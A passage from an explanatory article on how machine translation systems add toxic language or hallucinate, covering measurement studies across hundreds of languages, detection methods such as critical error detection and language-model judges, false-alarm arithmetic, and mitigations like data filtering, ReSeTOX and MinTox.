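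Six languages had rates above 2 per cent: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All but Indonesian and Tswana are low-resource languages, which in this study means that they had no more than a million publicly available sentence pairs for training. Low-resource languages tended to have the highest rates, but a language's rate had no clear relationship to the general quality of its translations (the correlation was −0.06). Some of the variation may come from certain languages having longer or more sensitive word lists.

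The rates also depended on whom the sentence described:

- Nonsense words, such as "blicket" and "doff": 3.0 per cent.
- Sexual orientation: 1.5 per cent.
- Gender and sex: 0.7 per cent.
- Ability, mainly descriptions of disabilities: 0.4 per cent.

The highest figure is relevant even though few people describe themselves as a "blicket parent", because nonsense words test for the lookalike errors that unfamiliar names and misspellings can cause. For example, the researchers noticed that "doff" resembles *dof*, South African slang for "stupid".

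The results for sexual orientation are more worrying because people actually write such sentences. The system sometimes translated "queer" into Spanish as *marica*, a slur, so someone who wrote "I am a queer parent" could appear to use a slur about themselves, much as the Instagram user appeared to call his own people terrorists. The frequency of the error varied widely between languages. Each description occurred in about 780 sentences on average, and "queer" led to toxic translations in 374 sentences in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French and 24 in Catalan.

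In about three-quarters of the flagged translations, the toxic word corresponded to the description of the person. In Yoruba and Luo, however, most of the toxic words corresponded to part of the template, almost always the word "worst" in "I think ... are the worst." Because the collection repeats each template many times, one bad translation or one doubtful entry on a list can raise a language's rate considerably. This makes the figures for individual languages less reliable than readers might expect from the huge number of sentences.

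### The human check

Costa-jussà and colleagues gave every flagged translation in eight languages to a linguist who was a native speaker, and asked whether the listed word was really toxic in that sentence. The last column here divides the confirmed cases by the 472,991 sentences:

| Output language | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 1.05% |
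| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 1.01% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0.39% |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.19% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0.16% |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0.03% |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 20 | 0.004% |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Overall, the linguists confirmed 94 per cent of the flags, compared with five out of 37 for the encyclopaedia sentences. This is good evidence that the system added toxic language, at least for sentences like these. But the lists were much less reliable in Persian and Simplified Chinese than in Spanish, and none of the six languages with the highest rates was among the eight they checked, so nobody has confirmed the top of the range from 0 to 5 per cent.

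The linguists also looked for toxic language that the detector had missed. For each language, they read between 255 and 280 unflagged translations, chosen from the kinds of sentence most likely to cause trouble. They found no misses in five languages, and the highest rate was 2.9 per cent, in French. Two problems make these low rates less reassuring.

The linguists had instructions to count only variants of words already on the list, such as a missing plural, and to ignore implied insults and slurs that the list left out altogether. The check therefore tested whether the lists contained enough word forms and did not cover errors like "attack them".

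Second, the 2.9 per cent is a share of all the unflagged sentences examined, not of the toxic ones. If 2.9 per cent of the roughly 472,000 unflagged French translations contained a toxic term, the detector would have missed nearly 13,700 cases, compared with 897 confirmed ones. The real number is probably much lower, because the linguists read the riskiest sentences. But a sample of fewer than 300 is too small to rule out that the detector missed more French cases than it found.

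### Scoring sentences with a classifier

A classifier is a model that learns to sort examples into categories, here toxic and harmless. The MuTox team trained theirs on recordings that people had labelled, 20,000 each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. An encoder turns each sentence into numbers, which should be similar for sentences with the same meaning in any language, and a small network uses those numbers to score the sentence. The classifier can therefore catch a threat made of ordinary words, and can score sentences in languages for which it has no labelled examples.

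*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniTOX, a successor to MuTox that uses a newer encoder and accepts about 1,600 languages. Given one toxic and one harmless sentence chosen at random from the same language, OmniTOX scores the toxic one higher about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for MuTox and 50 per cent for guessing. OmniTOX's figure for individual languages ranged from 66 to 97 per cent. These results cover only the 30 languages with labelled recordings, so its accuracy in the remaining languages is largely unknown.

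To measure added toxicity, the researchers score the source and the output and compare the two. They can't simply subtract one score from the other, because the classifier may give higher scores to everything in a particular language. A harmless sentence would then seem to become more toxic just by being in that language. They correct for this by calculating the classifier's average score, $\mu$, for harmless sentences in each language. If $z$ is the score of a particular text, then

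$$\text{added toxicity} = (z_{\text{output}} - \mu_{\text{output}}) - (z_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{source}}).$$

In words, the formula compares how unusual the output is for its language with how unusual the source is for its own. The software flags a translation only if it meets two conditions:

- The added toxicity is above a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each pair of languages where they had the data.
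- The classifier puts the probability that the output is toxic above 20 per cent.

The second condition excludes translations whose score has risen a lot but is still very low. Suppose that harmless sentences average −4 in Spanish and −4.5 in English, and that the threshold is 2.5. Two translations from Spanish into English might then score as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| | Source score | Output score | Added toxicity | Probability that the output is toxic | Flag? |
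|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult appears | −3 | 0.5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 62% | Yes |
| A bland sentence becomes slightly less bland | −7 | −4 | 0.5 − (−3) = 3.5 | 2% | No |

Both translations exceed the threshold, but the second is almost certainly harmless. The probability comes directly from the output score by the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

The correction for language applies only to the first condition, and the second uses the uncorrected score. If the classifier gives low scores to everything in some language, even a serious insult in that language may therefore not reach 20 per cent.

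### Results for 207 languages

Alastruey and colleagues used this method on four translation systems, with English on one side and 207 languages on the other. Two were their own, OMT-NLLB and OMT-LLaMA. The others were a version of NLLB-200 and Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model from Google. The shares of flagged translations were:

| System | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 1.10% | 0.07% |
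| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.25% | 0.06% |

All the rates are below 1.5 per cent, and Alastruey and colleagues conclude that none of the systems adds a meaningful amount of toxicity. They also warn that their test sentences may rarely trigger this error, and suggest that future tests use a more suitable set of sentences.

That warning deserves more weight than the conclusion. The sentences come from *BOUQuET*, a collection that Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025) designed to measure general translation quality. Linguists wrote them in seven languages other than English to represent dialogue, social media comments, instructions and other everyday kinds of writing. They include slang, names and emojis, so they are closer to real posts than encyclopaedia sentences are. But the first release had only 889 test sentences, and automatic quality scores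 suggested that it was easier to translate than an earlier collection of chat, news and health texts. Andrews and colleagues consider this ease an advantage because they want volunteers to translate the sentences into more languages, but it is a disadvantage when searching for rare errors.

The researchers set the thresholds using BOUQuET, the same collection they used to test the systems. They chose each threshold so that about 5 per cent of harmless sentence pairs would exceed it. The final rates are lower mainly because the second condition removes many of these cases. A cut-off other than 20 per cent would have given different rates. Unlike in the 164-language study, no linguists checked the flags, so some may be false alarms.

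### Why the figures do not show a trend

The two studies' figures are not directly comparable. The 5 per cent is the upper limit for a single language, while the 1.10 per cent is an average across many. The studies also used different sentences, detectors and systems, each of which can change the result considerably, so the lower figure does not show that the problem has shrunk.

How much added toxicity a test finds depends on the sentences being translated. Costa-jussà and colleagues ran one system on two collections of sentences and checked the translations against the same word lists. In Spanish, a linguist confirmed 1,827 cases of added toxicity in the HolisticBias translations and none in those from FLORES-200. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), about a Meta system that translates speech and text, reports a similarly low average of 0.15 per cent on recordings of fairly neutral sentences.

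*Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence about detectors. The team extended HolisticBias to eight languages, with human translations for comparison, and ran two detectors on the same output from NLLB-200. Rates of added toxicity reached 1.7 per cent with word lists and 2.3 per cent with MuTox. The detectors may well have flagged different sentences, even though the difference in rates looks modest. When the MuTox team compared the two detectors on speech, their results had a correlation of only 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

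| Study | Sentences | Detector | Share of translations with added toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-jussà and colleagues | 472,991 template sentences in English | Word lists | 0–5%, depending on the language |
| *SeamlessM4T* | Neutral recorded sentences | Word lists | 0.15% on average |
| Tan and colleagues | Template sentences in eight languages | Word lists | Up to 1.7% |
| Tan and colleagues | The same | MuTox | Up to 2.3% |
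| Alastruey and colleagues | Handwritten everyday sentences | OmniTOX | 0.04–1.10% on average, depending on system and direction |

The studies even differ on which direction is worse. With word lists and encyclopaedia sentences, NLLB-200 seemed to add toxic language three times as often when it translated out of English as when it translated into English. With OmniTOX and BOUQuET, a smaller version of the same system seemed to add it about 16 times as often when it translated into English. The system itself is unlikely to account for so large a reversal. False alarms from the word lists could explain part of it, and so could the 20 per cent condition, if OmniTOX is less confident about toxic language in less familiar languages than in English.

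Older and newer systems can be compared fairly only within the table of OmniTOX results, because all four systems there were tested on the same sentences with the same detector. The three newer systems did better than NLLB-200, which dates from 2022, when translating into English. This is modest evidence of progress. For translation out of English, the differences may mean nothing because the rates are so low. With 889 sentences, a rate of 0.06 per cent is about one flag for every two languages.

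### What a clean test can prove

A company might test its system on 1,000 sentences, find no added toxicity, and conclude that the problem is solved. But an error that occurs once in every 1,000 translations will often fail to appear in a test of that size. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen translations contain no errors is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a system adds toxic language to 0.3 per cent of its translations, the chance that a test of 1,000 sentences finds none is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians usually reject an assumption when it makes the observed result less likely than that. By this standard, a clean test of 1,000 sentences rules out rates above about 0.3 per cent, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of sentences gives a quick estimate of this limit.

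Applied to the roughly 4.5 billion posts a day that Facebook was translating in 2017, 0.3 per cent is an enormous number. The following figures are only an illustration of what a clean test would leave possible at that scale, and not an estimate of how many errors Facebook made:

| Sentences tested with no errors | Highest rate the test leaves plausible | Errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
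| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 135,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 4,500 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or even zero. But to show that a system makes fewer than one such error in a million translations, a company would need to test it on about three million sentences without finding an error.

Even this calculation favours the company, because it assumes that the detector catches every error. If it catches only a quarter of them, roughly what the word lists managed in the average language, a clean test of 1,000 sentences leaves rates of up to 1.2 per cent plausible. The calculation also assumes that the test sentences are a random sample of what people write. Encyclopaedia sentences are much tamer than Facebook posts, so a clean result on them may reveal very little about a platform. HolisticBias contains far more sentences about disability and sexual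 orientation than ordinary conversation does, so its average of 0.36 per cent would probably be too high for everyday posts.

A better estimate would come from a random sample of real posts, including the misspellings, dialect words and one-word captions that seem to have caused several of the known errors. The sample would have to be very large, and people would have to check the flagged translations. It would also raise privacy questions if it included private messages.

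### What the rates leave out

Both methods compare only two texts, and the test sentences have no real author. A translation that makes a head of government insult a guest on an official page counts as one error, the same as if the insult appeared in a message that nobody opens. The rates do not show who the words were attributed to, how many people read them or believed them, or whether anyone called the police.

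They also cover only toxic language. A word list would miss both the false report of Siddaramaiah's death and Grok's invented accusations against the Maldivian government. OmniTOX probably would too, because its training labels cover profanity, hate speech, sexual language, threats and bullying, but not false statements of fact.

The 164-language study is also limited because it tested only translation out of English. Most of the translation errors described earlier were from a less widely used language into English, and the good-morning error was from Arabic into Hebrew. NLLB-200 did not cover Dhivehi, the language of Modi's message to the Maldives.

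To measure the harm to people whose words were mistranslated, a researcher would have to combine the translations with records of who posted the original, how many users saw the translation and who complained. The platforms hold most of those records, and none of these studies used them.

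## Detecting harmful errors without a correct translation to compare

Researchers testing a translation system can compare its output with a professional translation of the same sentences, but a website translating a live post has no such reference. To stop the false insult in Marta's comment about the dog, the site would have to detect it almost instantly, using only her Spanish text and its own English translation.

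### Why a good score can hide a slur

Quality estimation means judging a translation automatically, without a correct human translation to compare it with. A typical model uses an encoder to convert the source and the output into numbers, then calculates a score for the whole sentence. It learns from translations that people have rated. According to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), such models now perform as well as those that also use a human translation.

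Their scores therefore agree with human ratings about equally well, but those ratings can understate the harm of a slur. Annotators often mark the errors in a translation, and a formula adds up the penalties. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes the standard formula, which subtracts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. A translation whose only error is a slur therefore loses 5 points, while a harmless one with six slightly awkward phrases loses 6. A model that predicted these totals perfectly would rate the translation with the slur higher.

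Quality estimation models also miss small changes that reverse a sentence's meaning. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper about checking translated manuals for farm machinery, cites a test in which even a strong model missed deleted negations and words replaced by their opposites. Most of each sentence was still correct, as it is when the only error is a single slur.

In 2022, WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, published a comparison of two ways to detect critical errors. About 5.5 per cent of the translations in its English–German development set, a collection for trying out systems before the final test, contained a planted critical error. Flagging the 5.5 per cent that an ordinary quality estimation model scored worst caught only 16 per cent of the errors. A model trained on examples of these errors caught 90 per cent.

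### Asking only whether an error is critical

Critical error detection replaces the score with a yes-or-no question: does this translation contain an error that could do serious harm? In 2021 the same conference ran a competition on this task. Specia's guidelines for the translators who labelled the data set out five categories. In these examples from the guidelines, the faulty translations appear in English:

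| Category | Source | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | "you're hurting the planet" | "may the planet kill you" |
| Health and safety | "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" | "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" |
| Names | "They are the worst band!" | "Cold Play are the worst band!" |
| Sentiment and negation | "I just edited it" | "I never edited it" |
| Numbers, times and units | "drive 20 kilometers" | "drive 20 miles" |

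Several of these would misreport what the writer said even without toxic language. The third makes the writer insult a particular band, and the fourth turns an admission into a denial.

The translators recorded the category of each error, but the competing systems only had to answer yes or no. A system could therefore get a good overall score by finding wrong names and numbers, even if it missed most of the slurs.

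The data came from comments on Wikipedia. Three people labelled each translation and the majority decided, according to Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*. About 28 per cent of the roughly 8,000 English–German training examples contained a critical error, so a system that never flagged anything would have been right about 72 per cent of them. To avoid rewarding this, researchers use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

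$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of errors the system flags, $FN$ the number it misses, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $TN$ the number of harmless translations it doesn't flag. A perfect system scores 1, and one that flags translations at random scores about 0. *INVAR-Agri* reports that the best English–German system in 2021 scored 0.55.

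### Errors planted on purpose

Critical errors are rare in ordinary translations, and finding them by hand is slow, so Chopra and colleagues made their own. They collected English sentences of up to 30 tokens, published between August 2024 and August 2025, from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and British government guidance, and translated them into German with DeepL. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to add one error of a specified type to a translation and leave the rest unchanged.

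The error types were much the same as in 2021: a wrong name, a wrong number, a reversed negation or sentiment, a changed safety warning, and added toxic language. Language models rarely produce openly toxic mistakes when asked for errors in general, so the researchers created a separate group by turning neutral translations into toxic or unsafe ones, for example by inserting slurs or offensive adjectives.

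The dataset has 8,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. Half the examples in each set contain errors, divided equally among the five types, so 800 training examples and 100 test examples are toxic. Language models checked all the labels three times, and people then checked the test set.

XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, scored 0.46 on the 2021 data. After training on the new examples, it scored about 0.82 on the new test. Chopra and colleagues attribute the improvement to balanced data and cleaner labels, but warn that GPT-4o's errors may differ from those that translation systems make on their own.

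The same team later compared larger models on both kinds of error. This table gives some of the MCC scores from Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*:

| Detector | Natural errors (2021 data) | Planted errors (2025 data) |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, trained on the task | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.96 |
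| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o came close to a perfect score on the planted errors but did worse than the much smaller XLM-R on the natural ones. Doubtful labels in the 2021 data may explain some of the gap. The planted errors were probably also easier for language models to recognise, since one language model wrote them and others helped check the labels.

A slur planted in a translation of government guidance may be especially easy to find, because such text contains hardly any profanity. A detector could catch most of the toxic examples by looking for offensive German words and ignoring the English. On a social network, the same detector would flag every faithful translation of a swear word. Neither paper reports separate results for toxic errors, so it is unclear how much the detectors relied on this shortcut.

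The models in the table are also old. Newer ones may do better on natural errors, but a high score on planted errors would be weak evidence that they do.

### Measuring how much the output depends on the source

Another approach is to look inside the translation system and measure how much the source text contributed to each translated word, since a word with little contribution from the source may be made up. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured this with a method called ALTI+.

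A translation model processes text in layers. Each layer gives every token a new numerical representation by mixing in information from other tokens. ALTI+ estimates how much each token contributed to each mixture, then combines these estimates across the layers to trace an output word back to the original tokens. The result is a set of shares, some belonging to tokens in the source and the rest to words the model has already produced. If $r_{t,s}$ is the share of source token $s$ in output word $t$, then

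$$\text{source contribution of word } t = \sum_s r_{t,s}.$$

Suppose that when the software translates Marta's comment, the word "bitch" gets these shares (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Share |
|---|---|
| *Qué* | 3% |
| *perra* | 38% |
| *más* | 4% |
| *bonita* | 7% |
| "What a pretty", already produced | 48% |

The source contribution is 3 + 38 + 4 + 7 = 52 per cent, which is fairly high because the insult comes from *perra*. The software gave that word the wrong meaning, so an alarm triggered by low source contribution would miss the error.

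Costa-jussà and colleagues treated translations with a source contribution below 40 per cent as likely hallucinations. They found a statistically significant difference in median source contribution between toxic and harmless translations of the words describing people in 84 per cent of the languages in which toxic language appeared.

This result is less useful than it sounds, because with hundreds of thousands of sentences, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Across all the languages, the average source contribution for these words was 40.1 per cent when they were toxic and 40.7 per cent when they were not. The test also counted differences in either direction. When the researchers tested specifically whether low source contribution was more common among toxic translations, they found that it was in only 59 per cent of the languages.

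A threshold of 40 per cent would have flagged 54 per cent of the toxic words but also 45 per cent of the harmless ones. The two groups overlap so much that no other threshold is likely to separate them well.

The researchers got a somewhat better signal by also checking how stable the model's wording was when it translated the same description with 30 different nouns, as in "disabled parent" and "disabled kid". Translations with low source contribution and very unstable wording made up 11.0 per cent of the total but included 22.3 per cent of the toxic ones. Flagging them would catch about twice as many toxic translations as flagging the same number at random, but only six in every 1,000 flagged translations would be toxic. The researchers say the signal helps to explain toxicity and is not meant as a detection method.

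Calculating source contribution also requires access to the model's internal numbers. The company that runs a system has that access, but most outsiders see only the output, so the suggestion that Grok relied weakly on Modi's message remains a guess.

### Hallucinations in more than 100 language directions

Very low source contribution is a better sign of hallucination than of toxicity. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) used it to look for hallucinations in more than 100 translation directions (English to Tamil and Tamil to English count as two). They studied M2M-100, a family of translation models from Meta, and SMaLL100, a compact model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model.

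The researchers used a much stricter test than a 40 per cent threshold. They set their limit at the score below which only 0.02 per cent of translations between widely used languages fell, choosing those languages because they expected the models to do well on them. They then discarded any candidate hallucination that two other automatic measures rated as reasonably close to the source. This should produce few false alarms, but it may miss hallucinations that keep part of the original message.

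A simpler test covers outputs that get stuck repeating themselves. The software counts how often the most common four-word sequence occurs in the source, then does the same for the output. If the output's count is higher by two or more and the translation is also poor, the output is classed as a hallucination.

Hallucination rates depended enormously on how much training text a language had. These are the averages for translation to and from English:

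| Model | Low-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest M2M | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| Largest M2M | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

A few very bad language pairs raise the low-resource averages. The median for the largest M2M model, for example, was only 2.2 per cent. SMaLL100 did better than the larger M2M models, perhaps because its small decoder depends more on the encoder's representation of the source. It was also trained on the same number of sentences for every translation direction, so widely used languages did not dominate.

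The models hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it. The medium-sized M2M model did so in 4.1 per cent of translations out of English and 2.3 per cent of translations into it. Overall, the models hallucinated no more on medical texts than on encyclopaedia sentences, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies of smaller models had found the opposite.

Guerreiro and colleagues used the word lists from *No Language Left Behind* to search the hallucinations for toxic language. They found it almost entirely in translations from English into low-resource languages. In Tamil, more than one hallucination in eight contained a listed term. This figure may be unreliable because Tamil is one of the languages that Costa-jussà and colleagues considered unsuitable for word-list searches.

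Different models produced the same toxic hallucinations for several unrelated sentences, and larger models did not necessarily produce fewer. The researchers found exact matches in the web text behind the training data, where the toxic sentences were wrongly paired with other text as translations. SMaLL100 learned some of the hallucinations from the model it was trained to imitate.

A company could use this repetition to detect such errors. If its software translates many different posts into the same insulting sentence, that sentence almost certainly does not come from the posts. This check doesn't require a human translation or access to the model's internal numbers. But it would not have caught the false accusation in Modi's message, which was apparently unique.

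The researchers also found that small changes to the source, such as a misspelling or a capitalisation error, sometimes caused hallucinations. Sentences that the models had translated well were almost as vulnerable as others. So a good score for a correctly spelled post does not guarantee that the software can handle the same post with a typing error.

Large language models failed differently. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT was more likely to answer in the wrong language, add extra text or reply that it could not translate the sentence. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers asked again. Translating a post twice and comparing the results might therefore reveal some hallucinations, but not ones that the system repeats.

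### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a large language model to find the errors in a translation. The model receives the source, the translation and written instructions, then marks each faulty passage and rates its severity. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) used both this method and ordinary quality scores on translated test questions. The two methods mostly identified the same collections as badly translated, but only the marked passages showed what had gone wrong. Marked passages are therefore more useful to a reviewer looking for slurs, because a sentence score of 0.87 doesn't show which word is at fault.

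Early language models were unreliable judges of translations. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) tested models including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 50 translations with obvious critical errors. Even the stronger models marked many correct passages as errors and had a more than 25 per cent chance of overlooking crucial information in the source.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, got much better results with newer models. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. The researchers compared the third linguist's marks and those of their automatic judges against the marks of the other two linguists. The best automatic judge used Claude to merge reports from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

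This combination found 82 per cent of the major errors in the standard, compared with 65 per cent for the third linguist. When it rated an error as major, it was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the linguist. An error counted as found even if the judge had rated it as minor, so fewer than 82 per cent would trigger an alarm set for major errors only. Popov and colleagues warn that systems that automatically block translations need further work on severity ratings.

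Almaghout and colleagues, at Apple, were more pessimistic. They compared four models with human annotators on several collections, one covering 70 language pairs, and found agreement too low to rely on in most settings. The annotators also often disagreed with each other.

Two kinds of error in their study are especially relevant to false attribution. The F1 score combines the share of errors an annotator finds with the share of marks that are right, and 1 is perfect. On English–German and Chinese–English translations, the scores were:

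| Type of error | Two humans compared | Models compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Output that is not really a translation | 0.17 | 0 |

The models matched none of the human marks in the second row, where the most extreme hallucinations would probably belong. But such outputs are rare, and human annotators hardly agreed on them either. The study had no separate category for added toxic language.

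The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Popov and colleagues used stronger models and gave them carefully chosen examples of marked errors, while Almaghout and colleagues gave only instructions and mostly turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The studies also covered different languages. When Popov's team tested their best judge on translations from English into Italian and Chinese, only about a tenth of the passages it marked matched the human annotations. They think this is mainly because those annotators had marked far fewer errors, but a company choosing a detector would want to know how many of the extra marks were false alarms.

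### Eleven false alarms for every real error

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if harmful errors are rare. Suppose a site translates a million posts, and 1,000 of the translations contain a harmful error. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It will flag

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 900$$

harmful translations and

$$0.01 \times 999{,}000 = 9{,}990$$

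harmless ones. Someone who checks all 10,890 flags will find a real error in about one out of twelve, and the other 100 errors will never reach them.

The result depends heavily on how common the errors are. The next table applies the same detector to a million translations each time:

| Share of translations with a harmful error | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | MCC |
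|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the planted-error test | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 0.89 |
| 5.5%, as in the 2022 data | 49,500 | 9,450 | 84% | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.09 |

The detector is equally good in every row. It can therefore look almost ready for use in a test where half the translations are faulty, even though nearly all its alarms might be false on a real platform. For at least half of its alarms to be true when one translation in 1,000 is harmful, the detector can wrongly flag at most about 0.09 per cent of harmless translations. A test set with 500 harmless examples, like the one for planted errors, is far too small to measure a rate that low.

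Human review becomes impractical on a large platform. Checking the 10,890 flags at one minute each would take about 180 hours. In 2017, Facebook was translating 4,500 times as many posts every day. At the same rate of flags, it would have needed roughly 100,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, all able to read both languages. Those reviewers would be hardest to find for low-resource languages, which have the most hallucinations.

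A site can reduce the work by running a cheap detector on every translation and a slower one only on the translations the first detector flags. Popov and colleagues estimate that their three-model judge costs about $1,720 for 10,000 passages, compared with $48,920 for a professional linguist to annotate them fully. At that price, judging all million translations would cost $172,000, but judging only the 10,890 flagged ones would cost less than $1,900.

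If the second detector keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and removes 90 per cent of the false ones, reviewers would receive 810 real errors and 999 false alarms. That is a much more manageable workload, but 190 errors would now get through instead of 100. The calculation also assumes that the second detector does as well on the flagged translations as on others, when the flagged ones may be the hardest to judge.

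How many false alarms a site can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. Reviewers who dismiss eleven warnings in a row may dismiss the twelfth without reading it properly. Their decisions can also come too late, since a post may get most of its readers within hours. If reviewers can't keep up, the site could send them the flagged posts with the largest audiences first. That would have helped with the insult on Aung San Suu Kyi's page, but probably not with a construction worker's photograph, because only a few people needed to see it before one of them called the police.

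## Preventing and filtering added toxic language

Reviewers would have fewer alarms to check if translation software made fewer errors or corrected them before anyone saw them. A developer can remove bad examples from the training data, steer the model away from insults during translation, or change what readers see afterwards. Several of these measures can also remove an insult that the person really wrote.

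### Training pairs that teach the error

Translation models learn from far more sentence pairs than people could read. *No Language Left Behind* used over 18 billion, many of them matched or generated by software. Some pairs are wrong, and if a harmless English sentence is paired with an obscene Spanish one, training makes the model more likely to produce the obscenity when it translates similar English.

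A filter can find many of these pairs by counting the listed toxic words on each side and discarding the pair if the counts differ. Costa-jussà and colleagues tried this on small models that translated from English into eight languages. They trained each model four times, with a different filter each time, and counted the toxic language that their word lists detected in the translations. This table adds up their results:

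| Pairs removed before training | Detections in all eight languages | Detections in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,080 | 2,320 |
| Toxic word counts differ by more than one | 14,007 | 1,171 |
| Toxic word counts differ at all | 1,853 | 247 |
| Either side contains a toxic word | 1,304 | 0 |

Removing every unequal pair cut the detections by 89 per cent. The more lenient filter cut them much less, and detections rose in three languages, probably because a single stray insult is enough to make a pair harmful.

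The unfiltered French model accounts for 42 per cent of the detections among unfiltered models. Something else may have been wrong with it, because its translations were also much worse than those of the filtered French models. Excluding French, filtering still reduced detections by 91 per cent. In the other seven languages, filtering changed the quality score by less than one point out of 100.

That score came from encyclopaedia sentences, which contain hardly any swearing, so it doesn't measure whether the models could still translate a real insult. The harshest filter removes every insult from the training data, so a model trained on what remains would have little basis for translating an abusive message.

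Developers have also filtered the training data of large systems. *SeamlessM4T* reports 63 per cent less added toxicity than Whisper large-v2 in the languages that both cover, and suggests that filtering may have contributed. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

The main drawback is that a developer who finds a problem in a finished system has to retrain it. This can be too expensive for a large model, so researchers have looked for ways to correct individual translations instead.

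### ReSeTOX: adjusting the model's attention

Translation software often uses beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once, extends each of them and retains the most probable. ReSeTOX, short for "redo search if toxic", intervenes in this search:

1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token, and a toxicity detector checks the partial translation.
2. If the detector finds nothing, the search continues as usual.
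3. If it finds toxic language, the software calculates a penalty. The penalty is higher if toxic continuations are probable, and also if the new probabilities move far from the original ones.
4. The software makes one small adjustment to the model's attention, in the direction that reduces the penalty.
5. The model recalculates the probabilities, and the search continues with the new ones.

Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next. ReSeTOX changes only the numbers that the model has calculated for the current sentence, so the next sentence starts afresh. The penalty is

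$$L = 0.8\,L_{\text{toxicity}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{change}},$$

where the second term discourages the model from avoiding an insult by writing something unrelated. The researchers chose these weights because quality began to fall when they gave toxicity more than 0.8.

ReSeTOX's results vary from sentence to sentence. The French translation of a sentence calling a friend "a stinky guy" contained the obscenity *putain*, which ReSeTOX replaced with *puant*, the French for "stinky". A Spanish translation turned "dreadlocked grandfathers" into grandfathers "with tits". ReSeTOX changed this to "daring" grandfathers, which is harmless but still wrong.

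*ReSeTOX* reduced added toxicity by an average of 57 per cent across 164 languages, compared with using the same translation model, a small version of NLLB-200, without it. The test used HolisticBias sentences for which that model had already added toxic language.

The paper also reports that ReSeTOX kept 99.5 per cent of translation quality. In the detailed results, this figure covers six widely used languages and encyclopaedia sentences in which the model had added no real toxic language, so it mainly shows that ReSeTOX does little damage when there is nothing to correct. Translations that did need correcting kept 94 to 95 per cent of their measured similarity to the source, so they apparently lost some of the meaning along with the insult.

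Three Spanish speakers compared 200 translations and generally preferred those from ReSeTOX, for both accuracy and lower toxicity. They were instructed to prefer a translation that omitted a phrase over one that mistranslated it. This is reasonable when the mistranslation is an insult, but it favours a method that often leaves things out.

Deleting the toxic word works worse than ReSeTOX and leaves fragments such as *Hola soy un abuelo sin* ("Hello I'm a grandfather without"). When scored with a language model, the Spanish text was far less natural after deletion than after ReSeTOX.

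ReSeTOX tended to work better when source contribution was low, at least in low-resource languages. This makes sense, because adjusting attention can help when the model has relied too little on the source. It can't do much if the model has learned the wrong meaning of a word. For that problem, the researchers recommend filtering the training data.

### MinTox: translating again without the word

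Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2024), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, introduced a simpler method called MinTox:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
2. A detector searches the translation for listed toxic words. If it finds none, the system keeps the translation.
3. If it finds one, it searches the source as well. If the source also contains a listed word, the system keeps the translation.
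4. Otherwise, the system translates the sentence again and rejects any candidate that contains the toxic word it found.

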